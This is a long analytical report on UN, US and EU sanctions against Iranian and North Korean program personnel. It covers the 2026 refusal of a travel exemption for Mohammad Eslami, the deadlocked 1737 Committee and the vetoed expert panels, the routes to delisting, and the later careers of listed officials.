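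Austria's ambassador, Christian Ebner, replied that his country had asked for the exemption although it was "only the host state". He said Austria was obliged to deny Eslami entry once the committee refused.

Austria has the stronger legal case if the UN sanctions are in force. Under Article 103 of the UN Charter, a state's Charter obligations take priority over its obligations under other agreements, including an agreement with the IAEA. The 2010 resolution allows the committee, not the host country alone, to grant an exemption based on Article XV of the IAEA's statute, which covers the privileges and immunities of the agency and its delegates.

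If the sanctions are not in force, Iran is right, because Austria had no obligation that conflicted with its duties as host. The host-country argument therefore depends almost entirely on the dispute over snapback. Russia denies that the committee exists, so it could not accept the committee's refusal as an excuse for Austria.

Kamalvandi's warning has some merit even if Austria acted lawfully. Exemptions are meant to soften a travel ban, but because this procedure requires consensus, any one of the fifteen governments on the Council can prevent the head of another country's nuclear agency from attending the annual meeting of the IAEA's approximately 180 member states.

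### Why he could attend in 2025

Eslami spoke at the General Conference in September 2025, and press accounts differ on how this was possible. The AFP report in Khaleej Times says he attended "despite the sanctions against him already being in place". The Reuters report in The Times of Israel says that the 2015 nuclear deal had lifted the sanctions on him and that snapback reimposed them.

The dates support Reuters on the UN ban. The 2025 conference ran from 15 to 19 September, and the UN sanctions returned on 27 September, New York time. Security Council Report (2025) still called the 1737 Committee "lapsed" that month. Austria therefore had no UN ban to apply during the conference and no committee to ask.

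AFP may have meant American or European sanctions. American sanctions do not bind Austria's border police. An EU travel ban would not necessarily have kept him out either, because EU rules let a country that hosts an international organization admit a banned person for the organization's meetings.

### Other exemptions and violations

The 1718 Committee handled a similar request differently in February 2018. South Korea asked for an exemption so that Choe Hwi, the chairman of North Korea's sports committee, could attend the Winter Olympics in Pyeongchang with a North Korean delegation. The Council had listed him in June 2017 as a senior propaganda official. No member of the 1718 Committee objected, and Choe attended the opening. Kim Yo-jong, Kim Jong Un's sister, came with the same delegation. She needed no UN exemption because the Council had not listed her, although the United States had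 designated her.

Any member could have stopped Choe's trip, as the United States stopped Eslami's. In 2018 the United States went along with an ally that hoped the visit would ease tensions, but in September 2026 it was fighting Iran on and off, after a ceasefire had collapsed in July.

Austria had admitted a listed head of the AEOI before. Fereidoun Abbasi-Davani, a defense ministry scientist on the list since 2007, addressed the General Conference in September 2011 and September 2012, while the full travel ban applied to him. Presumably the committee approved those visits, or at least no member objected. If so, Iran can fairly say that its delegates' access to Vienna has depended more on relations with Washington than on the wording of the ban.

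Most known violations involve a government that wanted the visitor to come, so nobody asked the committee for an exemption. In August 2015, news organizations reported that Qasem Soleimani, the commander of the Qods Force, had flown to Moscow in late July and met Russian leaders. The UN travel ban still applied to him because the nuclear deal reached in July had not yet taken effect. The United States protested, and the Kremlin denied that Soleimani had met President Putin. In those years he also appeared openly in Iraq, where the government wanted his help against the Islamic State.

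A more public example came in September 2023, when North Korea's Kim Jong Un visited Russia with Ri Pyong-chol, a leader of the missile program, and Jo Chun-ryong, who oversaw the arms industry. Both were on the UN list. Russia had voted for the resolutions that listed them, and it received them at official events in front of cameras.

These cases suggest that a travel ban works fairly well where the host government accepts it and the traveler goes openly. Eslami could not reach Vienna, although he held a high office and his government backed him. The ban hardly works when a permanent member of the Council issues the invitation, since that member can veto any response.

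### A committee without a chair

Austria's request went to a committee that had no chair and had not met since its return. Elected members usually chair the Council's sanctions committees and working groups, and the fifteen governments agree on all the posts as a package. The committee had no chair because agreement on the 2026 package broke down, as Security Council Report's *July 2026 Monthly Forecast* (2026) describes.

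The elected members sent their proposal to the five permanent members by October 2025 and got an answer only in late December. The United States apparently opposed Colombia's bid to chair the Haiti committee, and Colombia gave way. The permanent members then disagreed about whether the package should include the 1737 Committee on Iran, with the United States, Britain and France insisting on it and China and Russia refusing.

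From late March, Colombia looked for a way around this. Under its plan, the fifteen members would first agree informally on a chair for the 1737 Committee. The committee would then meet to appoint that person, and the Council would publish the other posts separately. The United States, Britain and France accepted this, although they had strongly opposed separating the Iran post from the rest. China and Russia apparently objected because a meeting would have implied that the committee existed.

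In August, *Iran sanctions dispute paralyses UN Security Council in record eight-month deadlock* (Massoud, 2026) reported that the members still had no agreement. The dispute also prevents every other sanctions committee, including the one for North Korea, from getting a chair until the whole package is settled.

In the meantime, whichever country holds the Council's monthly presidency handles urgent work, including exemption requests and proposals for new names. France was president in September 2026, so it probably circulated Austria's request. A president's own views can affect this work. China, which held the presidency in May, chose not to circulate the 1737 Committee's report, so the report had to wait until Colombia took over in June. Some members also prefer to keep the work to a minimum, because they think handling it as usual would reduce the pressure to agree on chairs.

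The deadlock has not affected all decisions equally:

| Decision on Iran | What it needs | Result since September 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Changing the list | No objection from any committee member | US proposal for an update not approved |
| Travel exemption for Eslami | No objection from any committee member | Refused after a US objection |
| Release of frozen money | For basic expenses, no decision by the committee against it; for extraordinary ones, its approval | 13 requests by June 2026, no objections |
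| Choice of experts for the panel | No objection from any committee member | Eight candidates rejected |
| Chair of the committee | Agreement among all fifteen members | No chair by mid-September 2026 |
| Longer mandate for the panel | Nine votes in the Council and no veto | Vetoed on 17 September 2026 |

A single government can thus block both a new listing and a travel exemption. Money for rent or medicine is easier to release, because the rule for basic expenses allows it if no one files an objection. According to Security Council Report, China and Russia protested in writing each time, but neither filed an objection. Objecting would have meant taking part in the work of a committee that they say does not exist. The National described the committee in September as unable to conduct any work, which is a slight overstatement.

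China and Russia blocked the list update and the experts because they reject the sanctions, but it was the United States, which insists that the sanctions are in force, that blocked Eslami's travel exemption. He would therefore have been unable to travel even if the committee had had a chair, a full panel and regular meetings.

### The end of the North Korea panel

Sanctions committees are made up of diplomats in New York, who have depended on panels of experts to find out whether someone has broken a travel ban or moved frozen money. These panels are small teams of investigators who report to the committees. The Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office's *Despite these vetoes of the Panel of Experts’ mandate* lists their tasks as advising on sanctions, reporting on how states apply and evade them, and assisting the committees.

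The Council set up the panel on North Korea in 2009. Its experts wrote to governments and companies with questions, though states did not have to answer and some never did. The experts also examined seized cargo, traced the owners of front companies and recorded journeys by people on the list. Those records were one of the few ways violations of the travel ban became public.

On 28 March 2024 Russia vetoed the annual renewal of the panel's mandate, arguing that the sanctions had become outdated and should have a time limit. Thirteen members voted for renewal and China abstained. The panel closed at the end of April. According to the United States and its allies, Russia was by then buying North Korean weapons for its war in Ukraine, so the experts had been investigating a permanent member of the Council.

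In October 2024 the United States, South Korea, Japan and eight other countries founded the Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team to continue the UN panel's work. Its first report, in May 2025, covered military cooperation between North Korea and Russia. The team can publish without the consent of Russia or China, which had nationals on the panel and could slow down or weaken its reports. But the team has no UN mandate, and all eleven governments are on one side of the dispute, which gives governments that do business with North Korea an easier excuse to ignore its findings. A bank in London will probably still take them as seriously as the panel's.

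### The veto of the Iran panel

The Council created a similar panel on Iran in June 2010, and it operated until the sanctions ended in January 2016. In the view of most Council members, snapback restored the panel's mandate for a year. But China and Russia had rejected the Secretariat's eight candidates, so nobody had started work when the mandate came up for renewal.

The vote took place on 17 September 2026, the same week as the IAEA conference. Anadolu Agency's *Russia, China veto UN Security Council Iran sanctions panel in contentious session* reports that the United States had drafted a resolution to extend the mandate, which would otherwise expire on 26 September. Eleven members voted in favor and two abstained, but China and Russia vetoed it. Russia repeated its legal objections and disputed the Council's right to hold the meeting.

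The American representative said that the Council had lost its main source of impartial reports on violations, and that only Iran and those who profit from evasion would benefit. She called the veto part of a wider effort to get rid of panels whose findings might embarrass Council members, citing North Korea and Mali. That is plausible, since Western governments accuse Russia of trading arms with both Iran and North Korea. But the immediate loss was smaller than her statement suggests, because the restored panel existed only in the resolution and had no investigations for the veto to stop.

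The committee still exists. Unlike the panel, it has no fixed term, as The Citizen's *UN faces contentious Iran nuclear vote ahead of General Assembly* points out, so China and Russia cannot end it by vetoing a renewal. But there is no longer any prospect of independent UN investigators who could establish whether states are complying. The IAEA still reports on Iran's nuclear program, but it counts uranium and inspects sites, and does not track people's travel or bank accounts.

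Enforcing travel bans therefore depends on someone announcing the visit. The Eslami case became public because Austria applied for an exemption. If a missile engineer flies to Beijing under his own name and nobody applies for an exemption, no UN investigator will now ask China for the flight records.

### What has happened since the veto

On 1 October 2026 the US ambassador to the UN, Mike Waltz, told the General Assembly that Washington would keep arguing for the UN panel and also set up an independent multilateral one, according to The National's *US pushes for new UN multilateral body to monitor Iran sanctions* (2026). He wanted the new body to examine Iranian arms exports and a reported Russian delivery of fighter aircraft to Iran. The North Korea team is the obvious model. Waltz said other countries could join but did not explain how the body would work, according to JNS's *Waltz blasts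 Russia, China for killing Iran snapback sanctions panel*. His examples all concerned weapons, so it is unclear how closely the body would track individual travelers or bank accounts.

Neither side has changed its position since. In November the G7 countries repeated that they would fully apply the restored UN sanctions, Sputnik reported. On 2 December Iran rejected the UN Secretary-General's latest report on resolution 2231, according to Tehran Times.

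Austria will join the Security Council for two years on 1 January 2027, according to People's Daily Online's *5 countries elected non-permanent members to UN Security Council* (2026). It will therefore have a seat on the 1737 Committee and be able to block other countries' exemption requests, but it will still need the United States not to object if it wants to bring Eslami to Vienna in September 2027.

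## How people come off the lists

Most listings and designations have no end date, so they last until someone with the authority removes the name. People sanctioned over the Iranian or North Korean program can petition the UN or the US Treasury, or sue in the EU courts. Twenty Iranians came off the UN list together in January 2016 because their government had made a deal, without using any of these procedures.

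| Route | Who decides | What the person has to show | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN focal point | The sanctions committee, by consensus | That the grounds for the listing were wrong or no longer apply | One objection, or no government's support |
| US Treasury petition | OFAC | That the basis was too weak or has changed | No deadline for a decision |
| EU courts | Judges in Luxembourg | That the EU Council lacks evidence or broke the rules | A new designation on other grounds |
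| Deal between governments | The Security Council | Nothing | Collapse of the deal |

### Petitioning the UN

The focal point is an office in the UN Secretariat that receives requests for removal. The Security Council created it on 19 December 2006, four days before it listed the first Iranians, and adopted new rules for it in July 2024 in resolution 2744 (UN Security Council, 2024). The focal point first checks that a petition addresses the original grounds for the listing. It then has four months to collect information from governments and experts, and two months to question the petitioner. After that it sends the committee a confidential report, and the committee has two months to take up the request. The process takes about eight months, or a year if the focal point uses the extensions it can grant itself.

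The report can cover the petitioner's "disassociation from past conduct", so an engineer who has resigned can use that to argue for removal. But the focal point may not recommend an outcome. The request counts as rejected unless a committee member or another government involved recommends within the two months that it proceed. If one does, the committee decides by its normal procedure, under which any of the fifteen members can keep the name on the list.

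The procedure is also risky for someone living in Iran or North Korea, because the focal point must immediately forward each petition to the governments of the countries where the petitioner lives and holds citizenship. If a scientist in Esfahan wrote that he had quit the enrichment program and wanted nothing more to do with it, the Iranian government would receive a copy.

Very few people have tried to get off the lists. The United Nations' *2023 informal report of the Focal Point for De-listing* counts 122 requests in seventeen years, across all the lists the office covers. According to the United Nations (2024), only two requests had concerned the North Korea list by March 2024, and two the Iran list. Both Iran requests came from organizations, so none of the 43 listed Iranians had petitioned through the focal point. Requests can also stay open for years. One from 2014 concerning the Iraq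 list was still open at the end of 2023 because governments kept asking for more time to review it.

The 2024 rules set firmer deadlines, but they apply only once the Secretary-General appoints a new head of the office. The resolution allowed three months for this, but in May 2025, ten months after the resolution, the United Nations' *Procedures for delisting* still described the appointment as pending. Firmer deadlines would currently do little for Iranians, because China and Russia deny that the 1737 Committee exists and so are unlikely to join even a decision to remove a name. The United States could also object.

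Under the new rules, people who merely share a name with someone on a list can write to the focal point, which passes the complaint to the committee. This could help a bank customer who has the same name as Ghasem Soleymani, a listed man who worked in uranium mining.

### Why the Ombudsperson cannot help

People on the ISIL and Al-Qaida list have a much better procedure. They can apply to the Ombudsperson, an independent reviewer who recommends whether to remove their name. The committee can overturn a recommendation only by consensus and had never done so by July 2024, according to Security Council Report's *Sanctions* (2024). A single government therefore cannot keep a name on the list by itself. By February 2018, 57 of the 74 completed requests had succeeded, according to the Office of the Ombudsperson (2018).

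The Security Council created the post of Ombudsperson in December 2009 only for the Al-Qaida and Taliban sanctions list. It was the largest UN list, and people on it were challenging their sanctions in court. In 2008 the Saudi businessman Yassin Abdullah Kadi, who was on the list, had won a case against the EU measure that froze his assets. European governments risked having to disobey either their own courts or the Security Council.

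Several governments have since proposed that the Ombudsperson cover every list, but Security Council Report notes that some permanent members oppose this. Any of them could veto the change, which needs a Council resolution. The Iran and North Korea lists have also produced less pressure for reform, probably because few of the people on them have property in Europe worth suing over. Governments may also want to keep control over removals so that they can trade them for concessions from Tehran or Pyongyang, which they couldn't do if an independent reviewer had already removed the names.

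### Petitioning the US Treasury

OFAC's regulations let a designated person argue that the agency had too little basis for its decision, or that the circumstances behind it no longer apply. The person can also propose a remedy, such as resigning from a blocked organization. OFAC may ask for more information or agree to a meeting. It sends a written decision but has no deadline for doing so.

Leaving the program is, on paper, the clearest way off the list for an individual. The Treasury designated most of the SPND personnel in 2019 for acting for the organization or supporting part of it, so proof that a man had left would bear directly on those grounds. Supplying that proof from Tehran is difficult and dangerous, because he would have to send a foreign government documents about his employment at a secret defense body. In August 2016 Iran confirmed that it had hanged the nuclear scientist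 Shahram Amiri, whom it accused of giving secrets to the United States. A broker in Dubai can hire an American lawyer and hand over his company records with much less danger.

### What the EU courts required

A designated person can ask the General Court of the EU in Luxembourg to annul the decision to list them, and the judges examine the evidence. The losing side can appeal to the Court of Justice on points of law. An annulment ends only the EU's measures.

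In July 2010 the EU Council froze the assets of Fulmen, an Iranian company, and its majority shareholder, a Mr. Mahmoudian. It claimed that Fulmen had installed electrical equipment at Fordow, the enrichment site near Qom, before the site's existence became public. Both denied working there. In March 2012 the General Court found the stated reasons clear enough but annulled both designations for lack of evidence, according to UK Human Rights Blog's *Reasons and evidence in Europe* (2012). Fulmen later sued OFAC without success.

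The Court of Justice dismissed the EU Council's appeal in November 2013. UK Human Rights Blog's *CJEU sets itself against secret “nod and a wink” justice* (2013) summarizes the rule that the Council must show the court its evidence, however sensitive, even if the person affected does not see all of it. This is hard for the Council to do when a member state proposes a name based on intelligence it will not release.

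On the same day, the Court of Justice ruled the other way on Kala Naft, which bought equipment for Iran's oil and gas industry. The General Court had annulled that designation for lack of evidence too, but the Court of Justice reversed that decision (Turmo, 2013). It accepted that the company's ordinary trade could count as support for the nuclear program. The EU Council could therefore win without proving a secret delivery if its legal criteria were broad enough to cover undisputed conduct.

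The EU Council used this approach against Sharif University of Technology in Tehran. In December 2012 it designated the university for lending laboratories to two organizations in the centrifuge program, Kalaye Electric and the Iran Centrifuge Technology Company. The university asked for the supporting documents. According to the General Court of the European Union's *Judgment of the General Court (Seventh Chamber)* (2014), it received an extract from a member state's proposal, edited extracts from working-party reports, a meeting document and internal notes. Such documents can show that governments made and discussed the claim, but not that it was true.

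The EU Council also argued that the university had sued too late. It said the deadline was 4 March 2013, counting from a notice in the EU's official journal, and the university had sued on 29 March. The court instead counted from 26 January, when the Council's letter reached Tehran, because the Council knew the university's address and had to write to it directly.

In July 2014 the court found "no evidence capable of supporting" the claims, according to Courthouse News Service, but left the freeze in place for two months so that the EU Council could offer better proof. The Council instead relied on a rule it had adopted in 2012, which covered anyone who gave the Iranian government material, logistical or financial support. On 4 September it told the university that it planned to designate it again, citing cooperation agreements with government organizations already under sanctions, and gave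 it eleven days to reply. The Council renewed the designation on 7 November.

Sharif University of Technology's first court victory probably freed it from the asset freeze for about two months before the EU Council designated it again. The university sued again and lost in April 2016, and the Court of Justice of the European Union rejected its appeal in *Sharif University of Technology v Council of the European Union* (2017). The Council also designated Bank Tejarat again in April 2015 (General Court of the European Union, *Judgment of the General Court (First Chamber)*, 2017).

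The courts therefore improved the EU Council's evidence and reasoning more reliably than they got people off the list. They are also most useful to people with interests in Europe. The General Court of the European Union's *Judgment of the General Court (Seventh Chamber) of 3 July 2014* (2014) decided a designation challenge by Babak Zanjani, a businessman living in Dubai. A plant engineer with no European bank account or customers has little reason to pay for a lawsuit in Luxembourg.

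### The removals of January 2016

When the Security Council endorsed the nuclear deal in July 2015, an attachment to its resolution named 20 of the 43 people on the Iran list for removal once the IAEA confirmed that Iran had taken its first steps under the deal. Iran had to disconnect about two-thirds of its centrifuges, send most of its enriched uranium abroad and disable the reactor core at Arak. The IAEA confirmed this on 16 January 2016, according to the Arms Control Association, and the 20 people came off the list that day.

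All twenty people taken off the list worked in the nuclear program, mostly for the AEOI or its companies. Of the 22 nuclear personnel, only Mohsen Fakhrizadeh and Fereidoun Abbasi-Davani stayed on, both defense ministry scientists whom Western governments connected with suspected weapons research. The missile managers and military officers also stayed on. The negotiators had apparently sorted people by field and removed those who worked in the fuel program, which the deal allowed Iran to keep within limits.

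None of the twenty had to resign, answer questions or promise anything to come off the list. Some may have helped dismantle equipment at Natanz or Arak, but they would have done so on government orders, and they would have come off the list even if other engineers had done the work. Behman Asgarpour, the operational manager at Arak, would have come off the same day even if he had retired in 2007.

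The remaining 23 also had to wait for events outside their control. Their travel ban ended as scheduled in October 2020 and their asset freeze in October 2023. Both would have ended sooner if the IAEA had concluded that all nuclear material in Iran was in peaceful use. In September 2025, a dispute over what Iran had done led to snapback, which put all 43 people back under both measures. One of them, the director of the Saghand uranium mine, had been free of UN sanctions for nine years and eight months.

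The Council can remove anyone from a list by resolution if no permanent member vetoes it. In 2025 it removed Syria's transitional president and interior minister from the ISIL and Al-Qaida list, according to the Sanctions Monitoring Board's *ISIL (Da'esh) and Al-Qaida Regime*. The president had taken office after the December 2024 uprising, and the Council wanted to help Syria's economy recover.

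### Whether anyone came off for leaving a program

Before the nuclear deal, nobody came off the UN's Iran list for leaving the program. All 43 people the Council and its committee ever added are on the restored list, and snapback would not have restored the name of anyone the committee had removed for resigning. Nobody appears to have come off the North Korea list by March 2018 either, since it then contained 80 people, the same number the Council and the 1718 Committee had added.

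The 1737 Committee evidently updated its entries for some people who had changed jobs, but did not treat a new job as a reason to remove them. The UN Security Council list has the note "Position changed" beside Ali Akbar Ahmadian, the chief of the Revolutionary Guards' joint staff. Another entry records that Mohammad Mehdi Nejad Nouri, who had run a military university, was a deputy science minister. Both were still officials of the Iranian state, so their cases do not prove that the committee would have refused to remove someone who had left state service.

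American practice is harder to judge, because OFAC often announces removals without giving reasons. If a scientist resigned and then came off the SDN List, the public might not learn why OFAC removed the name.

At least one of the thirteen people sanctioned in the 2009 Khan action, the broker Buhary Seyed Abu Tahir, was removed from the lists in December 2019. His conduct must have been a factor, because one of the laws behind his penalties requires the person to have stopped the sanctioned activity and to give reliable assurances not to resume it. But Tahir was a trader, and the network had collapsed more than fifteen years earlier, so he had no weapons program to return to. His case is weak evidence that an engineer still living under the government he worked for could get off the lists.

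### Whether a penalty without a way out can coerce

The strategist Thomas Schelling argued in the 1960s that a threat coerces only if the target can avoid the harm by complying. This is a serious problem for listing program personnel. An engineer at Natanz cannot end enrichment, but he might be able to resign. If he expects to stay on the list after resigning, the listing gives him no reason to do so. It may also tie him more closely to the program by blocking the foreign jobs and fellowships that might have drawn him away.

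A government could answer that its target is the state, which can get people delisted by agreeing to limit its program. Iran did so in 2015, and twenty people came off the list. The United States applied the same reasoning when it made Mohammad Eslami's trip to Vienna depend on Iran's cooperation. But this makes the individual a bargaining chip, probably one of little value. Iran also stood to regain oil sales, banking links and frozen state funds in 2015, and its leaders are unlikely to have given up centrifuges just to lift travel bans on people such as a mine director.

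Promising removal to anyone who resigns would be risky. Inspectors cannot easily establish that a retired engineer no longer advises his former colleagues. He keeps his knowledge, and his government could fake his resignation. These risks justify a demanding test for removal, such as several years away from the work and an interview outside the country, but they do not justify having no working test.

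The argument about coercion also does not apply to the other two purposes of sanctions. A broker whose bank has closed his account cannot pay a supplier, whatever he thinks of the penalty and whether or not he can appeal. A freeze may constrain him more if he has no way to get it lifted than if he can do so easily.

A permanent penalty can also deter others from joining. A physics graduate in Tehran who has not joined SPND can still avoid designation by working elsewhere, and the prospect of never getting off the list gives him more reason to do so. But once he has joined and the United States has designated him, a permanent penalty gives him no incentive to leave.

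## What happened to the people who were listed

A UN listing has not visibly ended the career of any senior Iranian. The table covers eleven of the 43 people on the Iran list. At least eight of them later held a higher post than the one the Security Council had listed them for. The other three stayed in the nuclear program or have no later post on public record. There is no public evidence that any of the eleven resigned, defected or were punished at home because of the listing.

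| Person | Post when listed | Later posts | Known travel | Position in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fereidoun Abbasi-Davani | Senior defense ministry scientist, 2007 | Head of the AEOI; member of parliament | Vienna, 2011 and 2012 | Died in June 2025 |
| Mohsen Fakhrizadeh | Senior defense ministry scientist, 2007 | Founder and head of SPND; deputy defense minister | None confirmed | Died in November 2020 |
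| Mohammad Eslami | Head of a defense training institute, 2008 | Deputy defense minister; roads minister; head of the AEOI | Vienna, regularly from 2021 to 2025 | Head of the AEOI |
| Mohammad Qannadi | AEOI vice president for research, 2006 | AEOI vice president for the fuel cycle | None known | No confirmed post |
| Mohammad Mehdi Nejad Nouri | Rector of a military university, 2006 | Deputy science minister, 2009 to 2013 | None known | Adviser to the defense minister as of late 2025 |
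| Javad Karimi Sabet | Head of Novin Energy, an AEOI company, 2008 | None confirmed | None known | No confirmed post |
| Ali Akbar Ahmadian | Chief of the Revolutionary Guards' joint staff, 2007 | Secretary of the Supreme National Security Council, 2023 to 2025 | South Africa, 2023 | Presidential representative for strategic projects from August 2025; not confirmed since |
| Mohammad Baqer Zolqadr | Guards officer and deputy interior minister, 2007 | Secretary of the Supreme National Security Council, March to August 2026 | Moscow, 2007 | Political adviser to the supreme leader |
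| Mehrdad Akhlaghi | Head of a missile manufacturer, 2007 | Head of the state arms maker | None known | Defense minister |
| Ahmad Vahid Dastjerdi | Head of the Aerospace Industries Organization, 2006 | Deputy defense minister; posts in the car and oil industries | None known | No confirmed post |
| Seyed Jaber Safdari | Manager of the Natanz enrichment facilities, 2007 | Head of an AEOI technology department | None known | No confirmed post |

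### Promotions in Iran

In the most recent promotion, Iran's parliament approved Mehrdad Akhlaghi as defense minister on 18 October 2026 with 237 of the 277 votes cast, according to Khaleej Times' *Iran parliament approves Mehrdad Akhlaghi as new defence minister* (2026). He replaced a minister who had died in the US and Israeli strikes of 28 February. He is almost certainly the man the UN lists as Mehrdada Akhlaghi Ketabachi. The Bulgarian newspaper 24 Chasa (2026) gives the same birth date as the UN entry, 10 September 1958, and reports that he once ran the missile manufacturer named in the entry.

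The Supreme National Security Council coordinates Iran's defense and security policy, and two of its recent secretaries, Ahmadian and Zolqadr, are on the UN list. Ahmadian held the post from May 2023 until Ali Larijani replaced him in August 2025 (Middle East Monitor's *In major reshuffle, former parliament speaker to head Iran’s top security body* (2025)). The next day the president put Ahmadian in charge of national strategic projects (Erem News (2025), in Arabic). Zolqadr succeeded Larijani in March 2026 (Kurdistan24's *Iran Appoints Mohammad Bagher Zolghadr as Secretary of Iran's SNCS*). In August Mohsen Rezaei replaced him (Asharq Al-Awsat's *Mohsen Rezaei Appointed as Secretary of Iran's Top Security Body* (2026)), and the supreme leader made Zolqadr his political adviser (Press TV's *Leader appoints outgoing top security official Zolqadr as his political adviser* (2026)). Larijani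 and Rezaei are not on the UN list, so Iran's leaders gave the job to two listed and two unlisted men in just over three years, which suggests that a listing made little difference to them.

The timing of a listed person's appointment shows whether Iran gave up anything by making it. Abbasi-Davani was head of the AEOI by September 2011, more than a year after the full travel ban began to apply to him. The job involves a yearly trip to Vienna, so Iran chose a man who needed UN permission to do part of it. He spoke there in 2012 as both vice president of Iran and head of the AEOI (Abbasi, 2012, *Statement of H.E Dr. Fereydoun Abbasi*). Iran also appointed Zolqadr and Akhlaghi in 2026 while the UN travel ban was in force.

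Eslami's appointment is weaker evidence. He became head of the AEOI in 2021, after his UN travel ban had ended, and regularly attended the Vienna conference until the restored ban kept him out in September 2026. Iran Watch's *Mohammad Eslami* lists posts before his appointment as a provincial governor, roads minister and head of an aircraft manufacturer. It also records degrees from universities in the United States and Canada, the kind of foreign study that sanctions now deny to others.

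The technical staff mostly stayed in the nuclear program. Qannadi worked as the AEOI's vice president for the fuel cycle, and Safdari moved from managing Natanz to heading the agency's advanced technologies department, according to Iran Watch's *Seyed Jaber Safdari*. Iran Watch's *Jafar Mohammadi* cites a claim by the National Council of Resistance of Iran, an exiled opposition group, that Mohammadi, the adviser on centrifuge valves, became chairman of a centrifuge manufacturer. The group wants to overthrow the government, so its claims need corroboration.

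Dastjerdi is the clearest example of someone who left weapons work. After a year as deputy defense minister, he held posts at a carmaker, an oil industry pension fund and other companies, and later advised the petroleum minister, according to Iran Watch's *Ahmad Vahid Dastjerdi*. Nothing links these moves to his listing. Retired generals often go into state-linked business in Iran, and his new posts did not get him off the UN list.

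### Promotions and falls in North Korea

Listed North Korean officials had similar careers, although some fell from favor. All five people in the next table are on the UN list, and the United States has designated at least three of them (Ri Je-son, Ri Hong-sop and Ri Pyong-chol). Information on their later posts comes from North Korean state media, which report appointments selectively, and the posts may have changed by 2026.

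| Person | Post when listed | UN listing | Later career |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ri Je-son | Director of the General Bureau of Atomic Energy | July 2009 | Minister of atomic energy industry from 2014 |
| Ri Hong-sop | Former director of the Yongbyon research center | July 2009 | Head of the Nuclear Weapons Institute by 2017 |
| Ri Man-gon | Head of the party's munitions department | March 2016 | Senior party post; dismissed in February 2020 |
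| Jang Chang-ha | Head of the main weapons research academy | November 2016 | General from 2022; head of the Missile Administration by 2023 |
| Ri Pyong-chol | Deputy head of the party's munitions department | December 2017 | Top party leadership in 2020; demoted in 2021; back in a senior military post by mid-2022 |

In September 2017 Ri Hong-sop stood beside Kim Jong Un in official photographs of what North Korea called a hydrogen bomb. By then he had been on the UN list for eight years. Jang appeared with Kim in a 2022 film celebrating a long-range missile launch and became a full general later that year.

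Two of the five were punished at home, but apparently for other reasons. The party leadership dismissed Ri Man-gon over corruption at a school for party officials. Ri Pyong-chol lost his place in the top leadership during a purge over failures in pandemic measures, but recovered his standing within about a year.

### Listed because they were senior

The Security Council mostly chose people who already held important posts, and such people tend to get other important posts whether or not anyone sanctions them. These promotions therefore do not show that the penalties were harmless. Ahmadian and Zolqadr were among the seven Revolutionary Guards officers whom the Council listed in 2007 by rank and position alone. According to Erem News, Ahmadian had already left the joint staff the year before.

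The nuclear engineers had also done well in their careers before anyone listed them. On 27 August 2006 President Mahmoud Ahmadinejad honored a group of them for their work on enrichment. According to Iran Watch's *Amir Moayyed Alai*, Ahmadinejad recognized Alai for managing the assembly and engineering of centrifuges and for operating a cascade of 164 linked centrifuges. When the Council listed Alai in March 2008, it cited his "involvement in managing the assembly and engineering of centrifuges". The wording is so similar that the governments drafting the annex probably took it from the award.

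Ahmadinejad honored Karimi Sabet on the same day for building and running equipment at Natanz, according to Iran Watch's *Javad Karimi Sabet*. Qannadi received a presidential medal for research that month (Iran Watch's *Mohammad Qannadi*). All three awards came before the first UN listings, so they were not a response to the sanctions. They show that the government already valued these people, who could probably have expected good careers whether or not they were listed.

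The table of Iranians has its own bias, because the press covers ministers and generals far more often than plant engineers. The eight promotions among eleven people therefore can't be used to estimate the promotion rate for all 43. If the construction manager at Natanz lost a job because he could no longer deal with foreign suppliers, newspapers probably didn't report it.

A fairer test would compare each listed person with an unlisted colleague who held a similar post at the same time, such as the manager of a neighboring plant. Nobody has published such a comparison. It would still measure only how employers reacted, and would miss private effects such as a promoted scientist's regret that he cannot visit a daughter abroad.

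### What it cost them

Listed scientists have said almost nothing in public about how the penalties affected them. None of the 43 Iranians appears to have published an account of a refused hospital visit, a child's lost university place or a closed bank account. The North Koreans are even less likely to speak. Their silence does not show that they were unharmed, because by complaining they would show foreign governments that the sanctions work, and their own government might punish them for it.

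Eslami's exclusion from Vienna is the best-documented loss for a listed official, and it hurt his government more than it hurt him. Tirone reported in *Iran warns of chaos if countries refuse to censure US and Israel* that at the 2025 conference Eslami promoted a draft resolution against attacks on nuclear sites, and other Middle Eastern countries elected Iran's delegation to a vice presidency. At the conference a year later, Iran had to make its case without him.

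There is clearer evidence of personal harm to Fereydoun Mahmoudian, the majority shareholder of Fulmen. He sued the EU Council for damages after the courts annulled his designation. In 2019 the General Court awarded him compensation for non-material harm, which includes damage to reputation, but rejected his claims for financial loss.

Fakhrizadeh's family is an example of how well a scientist's household could be protected inside Iran. Tehran Bureau, a news site on Iran, traced the family's business interests through public records. Fakhrizadeh founded a company in May 2003 to install surveillance cameras, and within a year his wife had replaced him on its board. The company later won contracts from the president's office, a university and Shia pilgrimage sites in Iraq. By 2020 the family's holding company controlled eight businesses, including an oil and gas trader and a farming company.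 Tehran Bureau concluded that the firms had done very well, although it published no profit figures.

Most of those customers were in Iran, where a foreign asset freeze has little effect. Fakhrizadeh also founded a trading company in December 2015, partly to import and export regulated materials. It went into dissolution in April 2018. Such a company depended on foreign suppliers and banks, so sanctions could have contributed to its closure, but the records do not include a cause.

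The time people spent under sanctions varied considerably. The United States removed Qannadi and Karimi Sabet from the SDN List in January 2016 and put them back in September 2020. For the more than four and a half years in between, foreign companies could deal with them at less risk. The United States also removed Javad Rahiqi, the head of the Esfahan nuclear technology center, on the same day in 2016, and Iran Watch records no new American designation for him.

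### Defiance, pride and defection

Some Iranians publicly dismissed the sanctions. In April 2007, weeks after he was listed, Zolqadr visited Moscow and told Iranian media that the trip showed how little the resolution mattered. The visit was lawful because no travel ban applied to him yet. When the United States designated Javad Zarif, Iran's foreign minister, in 2019, he wrote that the designation had no effect on him or his family because they had no property outside Iran, and thanked Washington for considering him such a threat.

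Zarif was a diplomat and Zolqadr a general, so neither statement shows how a centrifuge engineer felt about being listed. After Fakhrizadeh's death, the state broadcaster Press TV (2020) mentioned his UN listing in an admiring account of his career. It may have seen the listing as proof of his importance, but that would be the broadcaster's judgment, not necessarily his own. As far as is known, no listed scientist has publicly called being listed an honor.

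No listing is known to have caused a defection or resignation. Shahram Amiri, the nuclear scientist whom Iran hanged, was never on the UN list. Outsiders would have difficulty detecting a quiet resignation or a young physicist's decision not to join the program. If the American warnings of "professional, personal, and financial isolation" kept anyone out of SPND, no list or profile would include that person.

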